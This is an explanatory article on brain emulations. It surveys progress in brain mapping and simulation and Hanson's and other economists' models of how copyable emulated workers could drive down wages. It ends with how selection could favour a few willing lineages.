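# Competition among brain emulations: selection for less human minds and the share left to biological humans

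## Brain emulations and the ways one could be less human

A brain emulation is software that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to behave and work as that person would. Older texts call it an upload, and the economist Robin Hanson calls it an em. Nobody has built one. If engineers built one that cost less to run than a human wage, employers could copy a good worker much as they now copy a program. The copies would compete for work with each other and with biological humans. One worry is that this competition might favour the most productive minds over the most human ones. Another is that biological humans might end up with a small share of income and wealth.

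The economic argument dates to *If Uploads Come First*, in which Hanson (1994) asked what would happen if scientists learned to copy brains before they learned to design intelligent machines. He predicted a population explosion among the copies. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) gave the field its technical roadmap in *Whole Brain Emulation*, which followed an Oxford workshop that left social and economic consequences aside. Hanson returned to those consequences in his book *The Age of Em* (2016), which is still the most detailed picture of an economy that runs on emulated workers.

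### Copying a brain without understanding it

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides brain emulation into recording, mapping and modelling. Researchers first record a living brain, using electrodes or fluorescent proteins that light up in active neurons, to learn how its cells respond to their inputs. To map the brain after death, technicians preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, image each section under an electron microscope, and trace every neuron and synapse (the junction where one neuron signals to another) through the images. Modellers then write equations for the neurons, adjust them until the output matches the recordings, connect the simulated neurons according to the map, and link the result to a simulated or robotic body. The scan destroys the brain, but Hanson expected some people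 to volunteer anyway.

Emulating a brain does not require a theory of how it thinks. Hanson's 1994 argument for this assumes that a brain consists of small units, such as synapses or cells, with limited internal states and limited ways of affecting each other, so scientists could learn how each kind of unit changes in response to its inputs. He adds that brain states are stable under small disturbances, so small errors in the model of a unit should not ruin the emulation. If both premises hold, a computer that runs all the units, with the right states and connections, should respond to a given input with the same sort of output as the original brain. Hanson compares this to porting software, where a programmer who understands a program's language can move it to a new machine without knowing how the program works.

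The roundworm *C. elegans* is a difficult case for this argument. It has about 300 neurons, and biologists have had its complete wiring map since 1986, but nobody has managed to emulate it. Davy Deng, a doctoral student quoted in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, concludes that a wiring diagram alone holds too little information to simulate a brain. That does not refute Hanson, who asked for the internal state of every unit and the rules by which it changes as well as the connections. But it does show that his argument depends heavily on what counts as a "good enough model". Jeffrey Brown, another doctoral student at the institute, says that scientists have no consensus on what "good enough" means.

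Engineers who can port a mind without understanding it have little idea how to improve it, so in his economic analysis Hanson allows emulations only a limited set of tweaks.

An emulation must also reproduce the internal causes of behaviour at some chosen level of detail. A model that matches only the outputs is a simulation, a distinction Zanichelli and colleagues take from the 2008 roadmap. They give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely invent an answer. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

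### Copying, speed and saved states

Three properties of software make an emulated worker economically different from a biological one, and the most important is that it can be copied. Anyone with the file and a spare computer can make a second emulation with the same memories and skills, and the two then diverge as their experiences differ. All the copies descended from one person form a lineage. Hanson's 1994 example was a contract lawyer whose copy needs no childhood or law school, so the number of such lawyers can grow as fast as factories can build the hardware and somebody will pay for it. A firm can also train one copy and then duplicate it, which spreads the training cost over all the duplicates. Hanson expects wages to fall steeply as a result.

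Emulations could also differ from humans in speed, since a faster computer runs the same mind faster. Hanson calls an emulation at a thousand times human speed a kilo-em, and one at a thousandth of human speed a milli-em. A kilo-em would live through about 2.7 years in a calendar day. He expects hardware cost to rise in proportion to speed, probably from at least a million times slower than human speed to at least a million times faster. If he is right, an hour of experience costs about the same at any speed in that range, so an employer could use faster emulations to get work done sooner, but not more cheaply.

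Finally, an operator can save the complete state of an emulation and restore it later. After an accident the emulation loses only the time since the last save, and Hanson thinks emulations could afford an archive copy at least every five subjective minutes. An employer could also keep a rested, fully trained copy on file, start it for one task, and delete it afterward. Hanson calls these short-lived copies spurs and expects them to do most of the work. He estimates the saving at a factor of two or three, though deleting the copy loses whatever the worker would have learned from the task.

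### Where brain mapping and simulation stand

Biologists can now map small brains but cannot yet emulate any. Most of the figures below come from the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues and a companion essay by its project lead, Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026).

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | Complete since 1986 | Some specific behaviours |
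| Larval zebrafish | Under 1 million | Whole brain imaged; checking unfinished in 2025 | Single circuits, such as one for eye movement |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Female brain, 2024; male brain and nerve cord, 2026 | Whole brain with simplified neurons; feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex | Single regions, such as a 50,000-neuron column |
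| Human | About 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre of cortex, mostly unchecked | All neurons, with guessed wiring, far below real speed |

The map of the male fly's central nervous system is the largest so far. It covers 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). The tissue is the size of a poppy seed. It contains 124 million synaptic connections, and seven electron microscopes took a year to image it, according to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons.

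A map is also far from a working animal, as a dispute in March 2026 showed. The startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and ate, and its chief executive announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes something more limited. A model of about 140,000 simplified neurons exchanges signals with a virtual body every 15 milliseconds. A handful of output neurons select an action, such as grooming or turning, and ready-made controllers in the body carry it out. Learning and hormonal changes are largely missing. Critics replied in *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* that a short script (groom if dusty, eat if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* makes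 the same objection and argues that a proper test must compare activity inside the model with activity in a living brain.

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated all 86 billion neurons in a human brain on 14,000 graphics processors. The model ran at 1/120 of real speed, so five minutes of brain time took about ten hours. The researchers had to extrapolate the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells. Schons estimates that a human-scale model with very simple neurons would need about 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second, or 20,000 processors. Hanson's 1994 essay assumed 10<sup>15</sup> for illustration, ten thousand times less. Cheap emulations are therefore a substantial assumption, even if someone solves the biology.

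Schons guesses that a convincing mouse emulation could arrive in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the human date could be off by 20 to 50 years. He sees a path to a mouse wiring map, an early step, in about five years, but the McGovern Institute reports an estimate of 10 to 15. More important for the economics, Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, assembled from many people's data and without any individual's memories. A copied lawyer is employable on her first day only because the copy keeps what she learned, so a generic brain would have to learn a trade from the beginning.

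Other projects aim to model the brain less closely than an emulation would. Stanford scientists plan to collect data for five years and train a "digital twin" of the human brain on it, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The article also reports doubts about whether the plan is useful or feasible. A model that learned only to match the data would be a simulation by Zanichelli and colleagues' definition.

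Artificial intelligence has advanced far faster than brain emulation, but Hanson's scenario depends on emulation coming first. In 1994 he supposed that designing a mind from scratch might prove harder than copying one, and in *The Age of Em* he expected AI to be less than halfway to human abilities when emulations arrived. As of the end of 2026, AI systems that don't model a brain do a great deal of skilled intellectual work, while Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

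The scenario requires emulations of particular people, cheap hardware to run them on, freedom to copy them, and employers who still want humanlike minds when they can buy purpose-built AI. Sandberg's *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* quotes Hanson as putting the odds that events would match the book exactly at less than one in a thousand. He gave at least a 30% chance that the analysis would be usefully informative if its key assumptions held, and at least 10% without that condition. If his real estimates are close to those minimums, he gave the assumptions about a one in three chance of holding. AI progress since then counts against them. Sandberg points out, though, that the main economic mechanism, in which capital turns almost directly into labour, would work with AI as well as with emulations.

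### Two questions with separate answers

If the conditions hold, one question is which emulations would gain work, hardware and copies at the expense of the others. Another is how much of the world's income and wealth would stay with people who never become emulations.

How human emulations remain does not determine how well biological humans fare. Emulated workers might remain warm, funny, recognisable people and still take nearly every job from biological humans. Or they might lose most of their human traits while biological humans live well on rent from the computers. Hanson argued in 1994 that people with diversified assets could stop working and still grow richer. In the same essay, he told readers who did not want to be copied widely to get used to leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage", meaning descendants with a declining fraction of total wealth. A family can gain wealth every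 year and still own a smaller share if total wealth grows faster.

### What "less human" could mean

The first question needs a clearer idea of what competition might remove. The minds that compete could differ from ordinary people to very different degrees, and it helps to sort them by what engineers did to produce them:

- A selected mind is an unaltered copy of an unusual person. Nobody has changed anything in it, but somebody chose it out of billions.
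- An edited mind is a copy whose brain model engineers have changed, for example to weaken a desire.
- A partial mind is a component taken from a brain model. Engineers might run it alone or build it into an assembly with other components.
- Software with no human origin may do the same jobs but copies nobody's brain.

This ordering is rough. A copy of an ordinary person with a fear of heights removed is an edited mind, but most people would find it more familiar than an unaltered copy of a hermit who cares only about tax law. The scale also describes individual minds, not the makeup of a population. A population of unaltered human copies could still look very different from humanity if they all came from a few lineages.

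Hanson expects emulations to work perhaps 12 hours in each subjective day. Some people already do that and enjoy it, and a copy of such a person is a selected mind, as human as the original. Engineers might instead make an edited mind by removing the wish for time off from an emulation of someone with ordinary tastes. An employer might see no difference between the two workers. Their places on the scale depend on how they came to accept such long hours, which their behaviour at work does not reveal.

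A spur, a copy that lives for one hour, may have an entirely ordinary mind, with decades of memories, a sense of humour and opinions about its colleagues. Only its future is unusual, though the willingness to accept that future may be rare. Hanson thinks emulations would regard the end of a spur as the loss of an hour they chose not to remember, and in 1994 he compared such a loss to forgetting a party after drinking too much. Someone who sincerely feels that way could be selected for copying, but if engineers had to install the attitude, the copies would be edited.

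A worker without sexual desire could also come from either selection or editing. Some people feel none, and a copy of one of them would be a selected mind. Hanson notes that emulations do not need sex to reproduce and that their society might suppress it "as in eunuchs", though he expects demand for sex and romance to persist. Eunuchs show that people altered biological humans for their work long before computers existed. Edited minds could also differ greatly in how much they keep. Someone who loses only sexual desire can keep friendships, ambitions and a whole life story, while a mind with twenty such edits might keep very little.

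The language component is different in kind. Engineers might isolate the parts of a brain model that understand and produce speech, and sell them as a translation tool. Every neuron in the tool would be copied from a human one, but the tool might have no memories, plans or attachments. Copying human tissue faithfully is not enough to produce a person. Hanson mentioned such "partials" in 1994 and placed them at the end of the upload era, because splitting a mind requires the high-level understanding that porting avoids. An equally fluent translator that programmers wrote without any brain data would count as software of no human origin.

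### Productivity, likeness, consciousness and value

Productivity, human likeness, consciousness and moral value are four different things. A common fear about an economy of brain emulations is that whatever matters about human life will disappear because competition rewards output. That conclusion depends on several unstated assumptions about how the four are related.

Productivity is the value of a mind's output per unit of hardware and energy. Employers can measure it, and it has no fixed relation to how human the mind is. An exact copy of a brilliant surgeon and an exact copy of someone with no marketable skill are equally human. Competition between them changes which kinds of people are common without making any mind less human. Competition favors something less human only if edited minds, partial minds or ordinary software can do the work more cheaply, and nobody yet knows enough about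 brains and technology to say whether they can.

An emulation's likeness to a person also doesn't prove that it is conscious, meaning that it has any experience at all. Hanson observes that an emulation must act as if it feels, since it acts like the original, so many people will believe it does while others doubt it. The case for consciousness is stronger for an emulation than for a mere imitation, because an emulation reproduces the internal causes of a person's reports about feelings as well as the words. But that argument won't persuade someone who thinks experience depends on living tissue. No current test can settle the matter. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a neuroscientist at the McGovern Institute, says that no theory of consciousness is complete enough to make a measurement trustworthy, and that a theory that worked for human brains might still fail for machines.

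A customer who buys a translation pays the same price whether or not the mind that produced it is conscious. Competition could therefore select for or against consciousness only indirectly, if being conscious made a mind better or worse at its job or more expensive to run.

Moral value is a separate question, covering both whether a being's welfare matters for its own sake and whether its life is a good one. Most people would tie moral value to experience, but Sandberg, writing about the ethics of emulation, calls himself agnostic on whether a being needs experience to matter morally, and points to environmental ethicists who grant moral standing to species and natural environments. Even a fully conscious emulation might be miserable, and human likeness doesn't guarantee anything good either. 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation*, a career-advice profile, says that emulations may inherit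 human motives, but that humans can be "untrustworthy, selfish, and cruel". Editing the cruelty out of a copied mind would make it less like its original, and many people would think it better for the change. It is harder to say whether a life devoted almost wholly to work is worth less than an ordinary one, and the answer depends on what one thinks leisure is for.

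## Wages when workers can be copied

A wage stays high when employers want more of a skill than workers can supply. Training a contract lawyer takes years, so a firm that needs one this month must outbid other firms for existing lawyers. If the firm could copy a lawyer, the wage would depend on what a copy costs to run and the lowest pay it would accept.

### The contract lawyer's copies

Hanson made this argument in 1994 using the example of an emulated contract lawyer who does not care whether more people like her exist. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. The original will keep her job, spouse and possessions, so the copy will start with only her memories and skills. She might reasonably agree if she expects the copy to find its life worth living, which it might if its wages covered some minimum standard of living.

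The copy may not need a benefactor. If wages are far enough above that minimum, it can borrow the price of its hardware, repay the loan from its earnings, and still prefer its life to not existing, so a lender would fund it for profit. The original's feelings about copies affect the lowest income at which she would make one, since she may like the company and dislike the competition for work. But once she has settled on that income, she will keep making copies as long as the wage stays above it.

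Suppose each copy of an emulated lawyer spends $1 an hour on energy and upkeep and $2 on loan repayments, and the lawyer thinks life is worth living with $3 an hour left over. She will make copies while contract lawyers earn more than $6 an hour. Each copy adds to the supply of legal work, so the wage falls toward $6, and lawyers who need $50 an hour lose their clients. If a second emulated lawyer is content with $1 left over, she will keep making copies until the wage nears $4, and the first lawyer and her copies will lose their work too.

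Even if most emulations refused to live this way, the result would be the same, because a few willing lineages can supply any number of workers. The number of contract lawyers rises, but many of the original ones lose their jobs, and a large fraction of those working are copies of one person.

Hanson specifies in a footnote that the wage in this argument is the pay for a finished product, not for an hour of work. A lawyer who drafts twice as fast on the same hardware can therefore underbid her rivals and still earn more per hour. Copies will also borrow money to learn a trade that no emulation knows yet, if the wage exceeds an emulation's minimum by enough to repay the cost of training. Hanson expects the lack of an ordinary body to slow this at first, so he thinks janitors' jobs would be safe for longer than programmers'.

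The wage could stop falling at either of two floors. One is set by emulations' values, because almost no capable emulation would think a copy worth making for less. The other is the subsistence wage, below which an emulation cannot cover its costs, because any further cut in its living standard would reduce its output by more than the cut saved. Hanson expects the values floor to fall over time, as the emulations who accept the least come to outnumber the rest. In the example, the wage would then fall from $4 toward $3, which might pay for a computer but not for a biological lawyer's food and housing.

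### A growth model with machine workers

The lawyer's case covers one profession and takes the demand for contracts as given. If emulations entered every profession, the whole economy would grow, and that might raise the demand for labour enough to support wages. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, examined this possibility with a standard growth model and one added term. Output follows the equation

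Y = A L<sup>α</sup> K<sup>β</sup> M<sup>γ</sup>

Here Y is output per year, A is the general level of technology, and L is labour. M is ordinary computers, which help workers without replacing them, and K is all other capital, from factories to education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. If α is 0.25, then 1% more labour yields about 0.25% more output. Hanson makes the exponents add up to less than one, so doubling every input yields less than double the output.

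The model adds a term, U, to the labour supply, so that L = H + U, where H is human labour and U is the labour of machines that can do a human's job. Emulations are one of Hanson's two examples of such machines. The plus sign means that a unit of U replaces a unit of H exactly. Ordinary computers and machine workers both cost P per unit, and P falls over time for reasons outside the model.

An investor who buys a computer gives up interest on the money and loses value as computer prices fall. To be worth buying, the computer must earn enough each year to cover both. If prices halve every two years, they fall at a rate of about 35% a year. With interest at 5%, a $1,000 computer must then earn about $400 a year. Investors who can choose between ordinary computers and machine workers will buy whichever earns more, until the two earn the same. A machine worker earns the going wage, since it does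 the same work as a person. The human wage must therefore equal what the computer has to earn, and with a steady interest rate it halves whenever the computer's price halves. If prices halve every two years, the wage falls to a thirty-second of its original level in a decade.

While computers are expensive, a machine worker would earn less than an ordinary computer of the same price, so nobody builds one. Human wages rise with output per person, as they have in the past. They start to fall when machine workers first become worth buying.

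Output, meanwhile, grows much faster. In steady growth the model gives

growth rate = (a + α′h + γ′p) / (1 − β − γ′)

where a is the growth rate of general technology, h is the growth rate of the human population, and p is the rate at which computer prices fall. Without machine workers, α′ and γ′ are just α and γ. With them, computers supply the labour too, so α′ drops to zero and γ′ rises to α + γ. Hanson sets α = .25, β = .5 and γ = .02, with technology growing 1% a year, population growing 1.5%, and computer prices halving every two years, which makes p about .347.

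| Case | α′ | γ′ | Calculation | Growth per year | Output doubles in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine workers | .25 | .02 | (.01 + .0038 + .0069) / .48 | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Machine workers in every job | 0 | .27 | (.01 + 0 + .0936) / .23 | 45% | 18 months |
| Human-only jobs keep a .05 share | .05 | .22 | (.01 + .0008 + .0762) / .28 | 31% | 27 months |

In the second case, the number of workers doubles about every ten months. This is faster than output grows, so output per worker falls even as total output rises rapidly. In the third case, human wages rise with world output because customers will pay for services that only a human can provide.

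These results depend heavily on how fast computer prices fall. Falling prices account for about nine tenths of the numerator in the second case. If prices took five years to halve, the same formula would give growth of about 21% a year, and wages would halve every five years instead of every two. Because copying ties wages to the cost of hardware, wages would stop falling if hardware prices did.

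Hanson also tried a version in which machines take over jobs gradually. Every job makes the others more valuable, and machines start with the jobs where humans have the smallest advantage. The human wage equals a machine's wage multiplied by the human advantage in the job that machines are about to take. Human wages rise while machines do few jobs. If the human advantage has an upper limit, wages eventually fall almost as fast as computer prices. If the advantage grows quickly and without limit in the last few jobs, wages can keep rising. A limit seems likely for emulations, since an emulation has the same mental skills as its original.

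Machines could also replace human workers quickly. In one of Hanson's examples, humans' advantage over machines is three times as large in the 75th-percentile job as in the 25th, and machines go from doing a quarter of job types to three quarters in four years. Two centuries of rising wages are therefore weak evidence that wages would not fall once workers could be copied cheaply.

### Where the premises could fail

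L = H + U assumes that emulations and humans are perfect substitutes, which is the assumption that past automation supports least. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that a falling labour share, the fraction of income paid as wages, accounted for 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. Automation moved income toward capital but still raised pay. In the model presented in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI raises wages unless employers can substitute it for workers more easily than existing estimates suggest. But wages fall in that model too if AI and workers are perfect substitutes, and an emulation that can do whatever its original does at a desk is close to being one.

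Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) adds human and machine labour together, as Hanson does, and describes scenarios that differ in how hard the remaining human tasks are. If machines can do every task within 20 years, wages rise at first and then collapse before the last task is automated. If machines need only five years, the collapse starts in year three. In another scenario, a burst of automation makes wages collapse but leaves an endless supply of harder tasks that only people do. Wages then recover as capital builds up and labour becomes scarce again. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) likewise concludes that labour income can survive near-full automation if technology or capital makes the remaining human work productive enough. Good emulations would leave few tasks for people beyond those where customers insist on a biological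 human.

Hanson's argument also requires lineages to compete. If one lineage contained the only emulated contract lawyers, each new copy would lower the pay of all the existing ones, so a lineage that decided as a group would stop copying well before the wage reached the floor. Hanson assumes there are enough willing emulations to prevent a conspiracy to keep wages high, but he also expects some families to centralise decisions about copying so that they can recover training costs, much as software companies charge more than the cost of one more download. An agreement between two lineages would be more fragile, because the one that cheats gains all the new work while its rival bears part of the fall in pay. The agreement could also fail if a third lawyer were willing to be scanned. Cartels seem most likely to last in small specialties where training is expensive, and biological workers in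 those specialties would also benefit from the higher prices.

In the growth model, factories can build any amount of hardware instantly, and it never wears out. But Schons estimated that a single human-scale brain model would need 20,000 processors. While hardware is scarce, employers will bid up its rent until it equals the difference between what a copy earns and the least it will live on. Biological workers could keep good wages throughout such a shortage, but emulations would not, because most of their earnings would go to whoever owned their hardware.

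### The cost of the computing that replaces a worker

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) is more optimistic about total wages. It considers an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning that computers can do every kind of human work given enough computing power. Computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, which is the work the economy needs more of to keep growing. Other work may stay with humans because the computing power needed to automate it is worth more elsewhere.

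Once computers do all the bottleneck work, employers will pay a worker up to the price of the computing needed to replace her. Work that only people do pays less than that price, since otherwise firms would automate it. The labour share of income tends toward zero because the supply of computing keeps growing and the supply of human labour does not.

In a job that only an emulation could take over, a human could earn at most what an emulation costs to run, so expensive emulations would protect wages. Schons's estimate of the computing power a brain model needs is ten thousand times Hanson's, so at the same price per operation, the maximum wage would be ten thousand times higher. Software that ran the same brain with fewer operations would lower that maximum.

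Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as people did before, they would produce as much as they used to. In a competitive economy, the move could not raise total output, so their work outside the zone must already be worth at least that much. Their wages reflect that value.

This proof requires computing power and labour to be the only scarce resources. If the workers in the zone also need land, they have to outbid data centres for it. Restrepo accepts this limit but thinks the possible loss is small, partly because AGI would help to expand the supply of land and energy. Hanson's model, by contrast, has diminishing returns overall and includes other capital that does not get cheaper as computers do. Computing therefore becomes abundant relative to everything else, and its earnings fall.

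Even where the proof holds, it applies only to total wages. Pay in a particular profession can still fall sharply, especially if computing is already plentiful when the technology arrives. In that case, Restrepo finds, pay drops suddenly when computers learn the profession's last task, because its members have no other task to move to. A working emulation of a lawyer would let computers take on all her mental tasks at once.

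### Comparative advantage and a living wage

Some economists reply that humans will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning that they give up less than machines do to produce it. They are right, so humans and emulations can both gain by trading, but comparative advantage is a poor guide to how much the humans will earn.

Suppose an emulation can draft 100 contracts or translate 100 letters in a day, while a biological lawyer can draft one contract or translate five letters. She is worse at both, but she should translate letters, because she gives up only a fifth of a contract for each one, while the emulation gives up a whole contract. If an emulation costs $10 a day to run, and there are enough of them to do both jobs, competition will push the price of a translated letter down to about 10 cents, and the lawyer will earn about 50 cents a day.

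Restrepo notes that the textbook theory of trade allows for this, since a large enough country produces both goods and sets their relative price. Korinek gives the example of horses, which still have a comparative advantage over humans at some things, although the combustion engine destroyed much of their economic value. *AGI will not make labor worthless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people differ from horses because they can use new technology and own the machines, but it agrees that comparative advantage guarantees only work, not wages high enough to buy food.

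In an economy with only human workers, wages cannot stay below human subsistence for long, because workers would starve, labour would become scarcer, and pay would recover. Matthew Barnett, in a 2025 essay for the research group Epoch AI, points out that machines able to do all human work would remove this protection. The lowest sustainable wage would then depend on the cost of keeping a machine running, which could be much lower than the cost of feeding a person.

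### Barnett's forecast and the case for rising wages

Barnett puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at roughly one in three before 2045 and roughly two in three before 2125. These are personal guesses about the effects of AGI, not brain emulation. He thinks people might still live comfortably on investments, government support or charity even if wages fell that low.

Barnett argues that in the short run, AGI workers might multiply faster than the railways, factories and other physical capital that make labour productive, so each extra worker would add less output. In the long run, capital could catch up, but land and energy could not grow without limit. He thinks new technology may offset both problems for many years, but doubts it can do so forever, since even 1% annual productivity growth would multiply productivity by about 10<sup>129</sup> over 30,000 years.

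Wages fall much faster when labour outgrows capital than when only land is fixed. With exponents of .6 for labour, .3 for capital and .1 for land, and technology held fixed, labour growing alone must increase about 1,800-fold to cut wages to a twentieth. That cut would erase the roughly twentyfold margin over subsistence that Korinek attributes to the industrial age. If capital grows in step with labour, both must increase about ten-trillion-fold, which would take some 67 years at Hanson's 45% a year. A crash before 2045 therefore depends almost entirely on labour growing faster than physical capital.

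In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell argues that theory alone does not settle whether wages would fall. His basic results assume one kind of labour and one kind of capital, including robots, and a large increase in the amount of capital:

| If labour and capital both double, output | Robots still complement people a little | Robots replace people perfectly |
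|---|---|---|
| Less than doubles | Wages could rise or fall | Wages fall |
| Doubles | Wages rise | Wages could rise or fall |
| More than doubles | Wages rise | Wages rise |

Trammell thinks the middle row is a reasonable approximation today, because only a small share of output pays for natural resources. Emulations that replace people perfectly would then fall in the cell where the answer is uncertain. In that case, the wage in his model depends on what a robot costs relative to the equipment that workers use. If robots are expensive, firms build fewer of them and more equipment, which makes each worker more productive.

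With an exponent of one third on equipment, firms in this model end up giving each worker, human or robot, equipment worth half the cost of a robot. Human wages rise if that is more equipment than workers had before, and fall if it is less. If the cost of a robot falls to an eighth of its earlier level, the wage halves. If emulation hardware gets cheaper much faster than offices and factories do, as Hanson assumes, wages also fall in Trammell's model, though more slowly than hardware prices.

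Wages can also fall for a reason that the table leaves out. If capital that operates without people improves much faster than capital that people work with, investors will move their money into the first kind and leave human workers with fewer tools. Trammell shows that wages can then fall toward zero even when doubling all inputs doubles output. Barnett replied that the two essays describe almost the same conditions for falling wages, and suggested that he simply finds those conditions more likely.

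### Copied workers inside firms

The models so far treat labour as a single quantity, but firms need people with different skills. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, model what happens when AI workers join or compete with such firms. In their model, firms can rent any number of identical AI copies at a fixed price, while the number of humans is fixed. Imas and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, stress that their results follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts.

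The main example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Each specialist is good at one task and poor at the other, and a firm's output depends mostly on its weaker skill, so coders and writers are far more productive together. The coordinators are bad at both tasks but help larger teams work well. One AI copy costs 1 unit to rent, and a person who doesn't work gets the equivalent of 0.25. Before AI arrives, specialists earn 4.15 and coordinators 2.41.

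The first AI in the example roughly matches the average person working alone. All fourteen people keep their jobs, but specialists' pay falls to 2.90 and coordinators' pay to 1.30. They keep their jobs because a mixed human team is still better than a team of identical AI copies. Their wages fall because AI firms expand until the price of output drops to the firms' costs, which makes human work less valuable.

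When the AI becomes better than any human at both tasks but no better at coordination, specialists earn 0.39 and coordinators 0.48 in the illustrated outcome. The specialists have kept their jobs but lost about nine tenths of their pay, so employment figures would barely show such a fall.

Jobs can also disappear, either slowly or suddenly. In a variant where people can get 1 unit without working, a firm that mixes humans and AI gradually replaces its specialists as the AI's skills improve. But if humans and AI work in separate firms, a small improvement in AI coordination can make the AI firms cheaper and put all twelve specialists out of work at once. Reorganisation can also benefit some workers. In another example, AI lets firms grow larger, which at first raises the pay of human coordinators because large firms need more coordination.

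Emulations would remove much of the protection that humans have in this model. The human teams compete well because their members differ and the AI copies do not. With emulations, an employer could copy a good coder, a good writer and a good coordinator, and assemble the same team as many times as it liked. If each copy rented for 1 unit, employers would have no reason to pay a biological coder more for the same work, and the wage of 4.15 would fall to 1 or less.

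## Which people would be copied most

An employer who can copy any coder has to decide which coder to copy. In the contract lawyer's trade, wages fell because a few lineages would work for less than the others, and those lineages ended up doing most of the work. Hanson's 1994 essay treats this as Darwinian selection acting on people whose minds nobody has altered. The argument needs four premises:

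1. The people whom scientists scan differ in skill and in the terms they will accept.
2. A copy inherits both almost perfectly.
3. Lenders and employers pay for copies of whoever earns the best return.
4. The process runs long enough for small differences to add up.

If all four conditions hold, most of the population will eventually descend from a few people, and those people's values will become the norm without any individual changing their values.

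Something similar could happen to biological humans. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, an American religious group that averaged nine children per family for a century, and the worry that such minorities will eventually outnumber everyone else. But incomes have been rising for only about a dozen generations, which is too few for selection to catch up. Emulations could be copied fast enough for selection to keep up.

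### The first volunteers

Skill and attitudes to work vary among eight billion people, but selection can act only on those who are scanned. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson expects the entire emulated population to be copied from a few hundred brains, or perhaps a thousand, which he thinks would provide all the variety the economy needs. Most would come from among the world's most productive people. In *The Future of Slavery*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he describes the first volunteers as high earners at the peak of their careers, soon followed by the most promising young children.

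A thousand people is a small sample for an investor who wants extreme attitudes. If one person in a million combines great legal skill with contentment at the lowest living standard, a random thousand will almost certainly not include her. A sample of people with high incomes may be even less likely to include her. The investor would have to screen the public with interviews and trial jobs before the scan, then persuade the right person to let the scan destroy her brain.

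Being scanned early might matter as much as being suitable. If scanning a new brain costs far more than copying an existing emulation, or if cheap hardware lets the first emulations run very fast, Hanson expects them to build up experience and a track record that latecomers can't match. Billions of copies of the first few dozen people might then fill almost every kind of job. He also suspects that many early emulations would be cryonics patients, people whose bodies or heads were frozen after death, if permission to dissect their brains proved easier to get. Some very large lineages would then descend from people whom nobody chose for their skill.

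In his closing remarks in *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007), Hanson predicts that there may be far more male emulations than female ones, because men now dominate the upper ranks of achievement. If discrimination explains part of that dominance, employers who choose whom to copy by past success will pass over equally productive women, and that bias will carry over into billions of copies.

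### How faithfully copies inherit

Hanson thinks selection on values would be stronger among emulations than among humans because a copy starts with the original's whole mind, including its attitude toward hard work. A child gets only half of each parent's genes and then spends two decades learning from other people. Ideas from unrelated people can pull human children away from their parents' values, but Hanson gives the spread of such ideas less weight among emulations for the same reason.

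Copies begin to differ once they run. Hanson cites a finding that identical twins who grow up together differ more than twins who grow up apart, and he expects a member of a million-copy family to try even harder to be distinctive. Speed adds to the differences, because an emulation running at a thousand times human speed experiences about 83 years in a calendar month, and few people's values would stay the same for that long. An employer can limit this drift by making each new copy from an archived state instead of from a worker who has been running for decades. The new copies then start out identical to the archived state, but they lack whatever the older worker has learned since.

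Exact inheritance also limits how far selection can go. Biological evolution keeps producing new variation through mutation and the mixing of genes, but copying a file involves neither. Selection among unaltered minds can make the most willing volunteer's attitudes universal, but cannot by itself produce anyone more willing than she is. Hanson writes that once the most extreme of the original people have taken over, values can change only as fast as they drift with age or adjust to extreme circumstances. Altering the brain model would remove this limit, but the result would be an edited mind.

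### Lenders, employers and the law

A lender wants a borrower who will keep paying if wages fall. In the earlier example, one lawyer's copies needed at least $6 an hour and her rival's needed $4. If the wage falls to $4.50, the first lawyer's copies would rather not go on, while the rival's copies still earn 50 cents an hour more than they need. A sensible lender will prefer the rival even if the two are equally skilled. Hanson therefore expects investors to look for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values". He expects this to speed up selection, since investors need not wait for the less willing lineages to fail.

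Such lending works only if someone enforces the loans. Hanson suggests that lenders could refuse to lend to any emulation if another copy from its lineage had deliberately defaulted, or could lend to the lineage as a whole. Either practice would give lineages a reason to police their own members.

Hughes mainly objects that a legislature can change what makes a worker attractive to employers. He says that employers already prefer people who work long hours and never organise, and that governments have responded with labour law. In the debate with Hanson, he proposes a maximum working week of 50 hours, a ban on drugs or chips that create loyalty, and a requirement that every emulation spend at least 30% of its computing time on its own unpaid pursuits.

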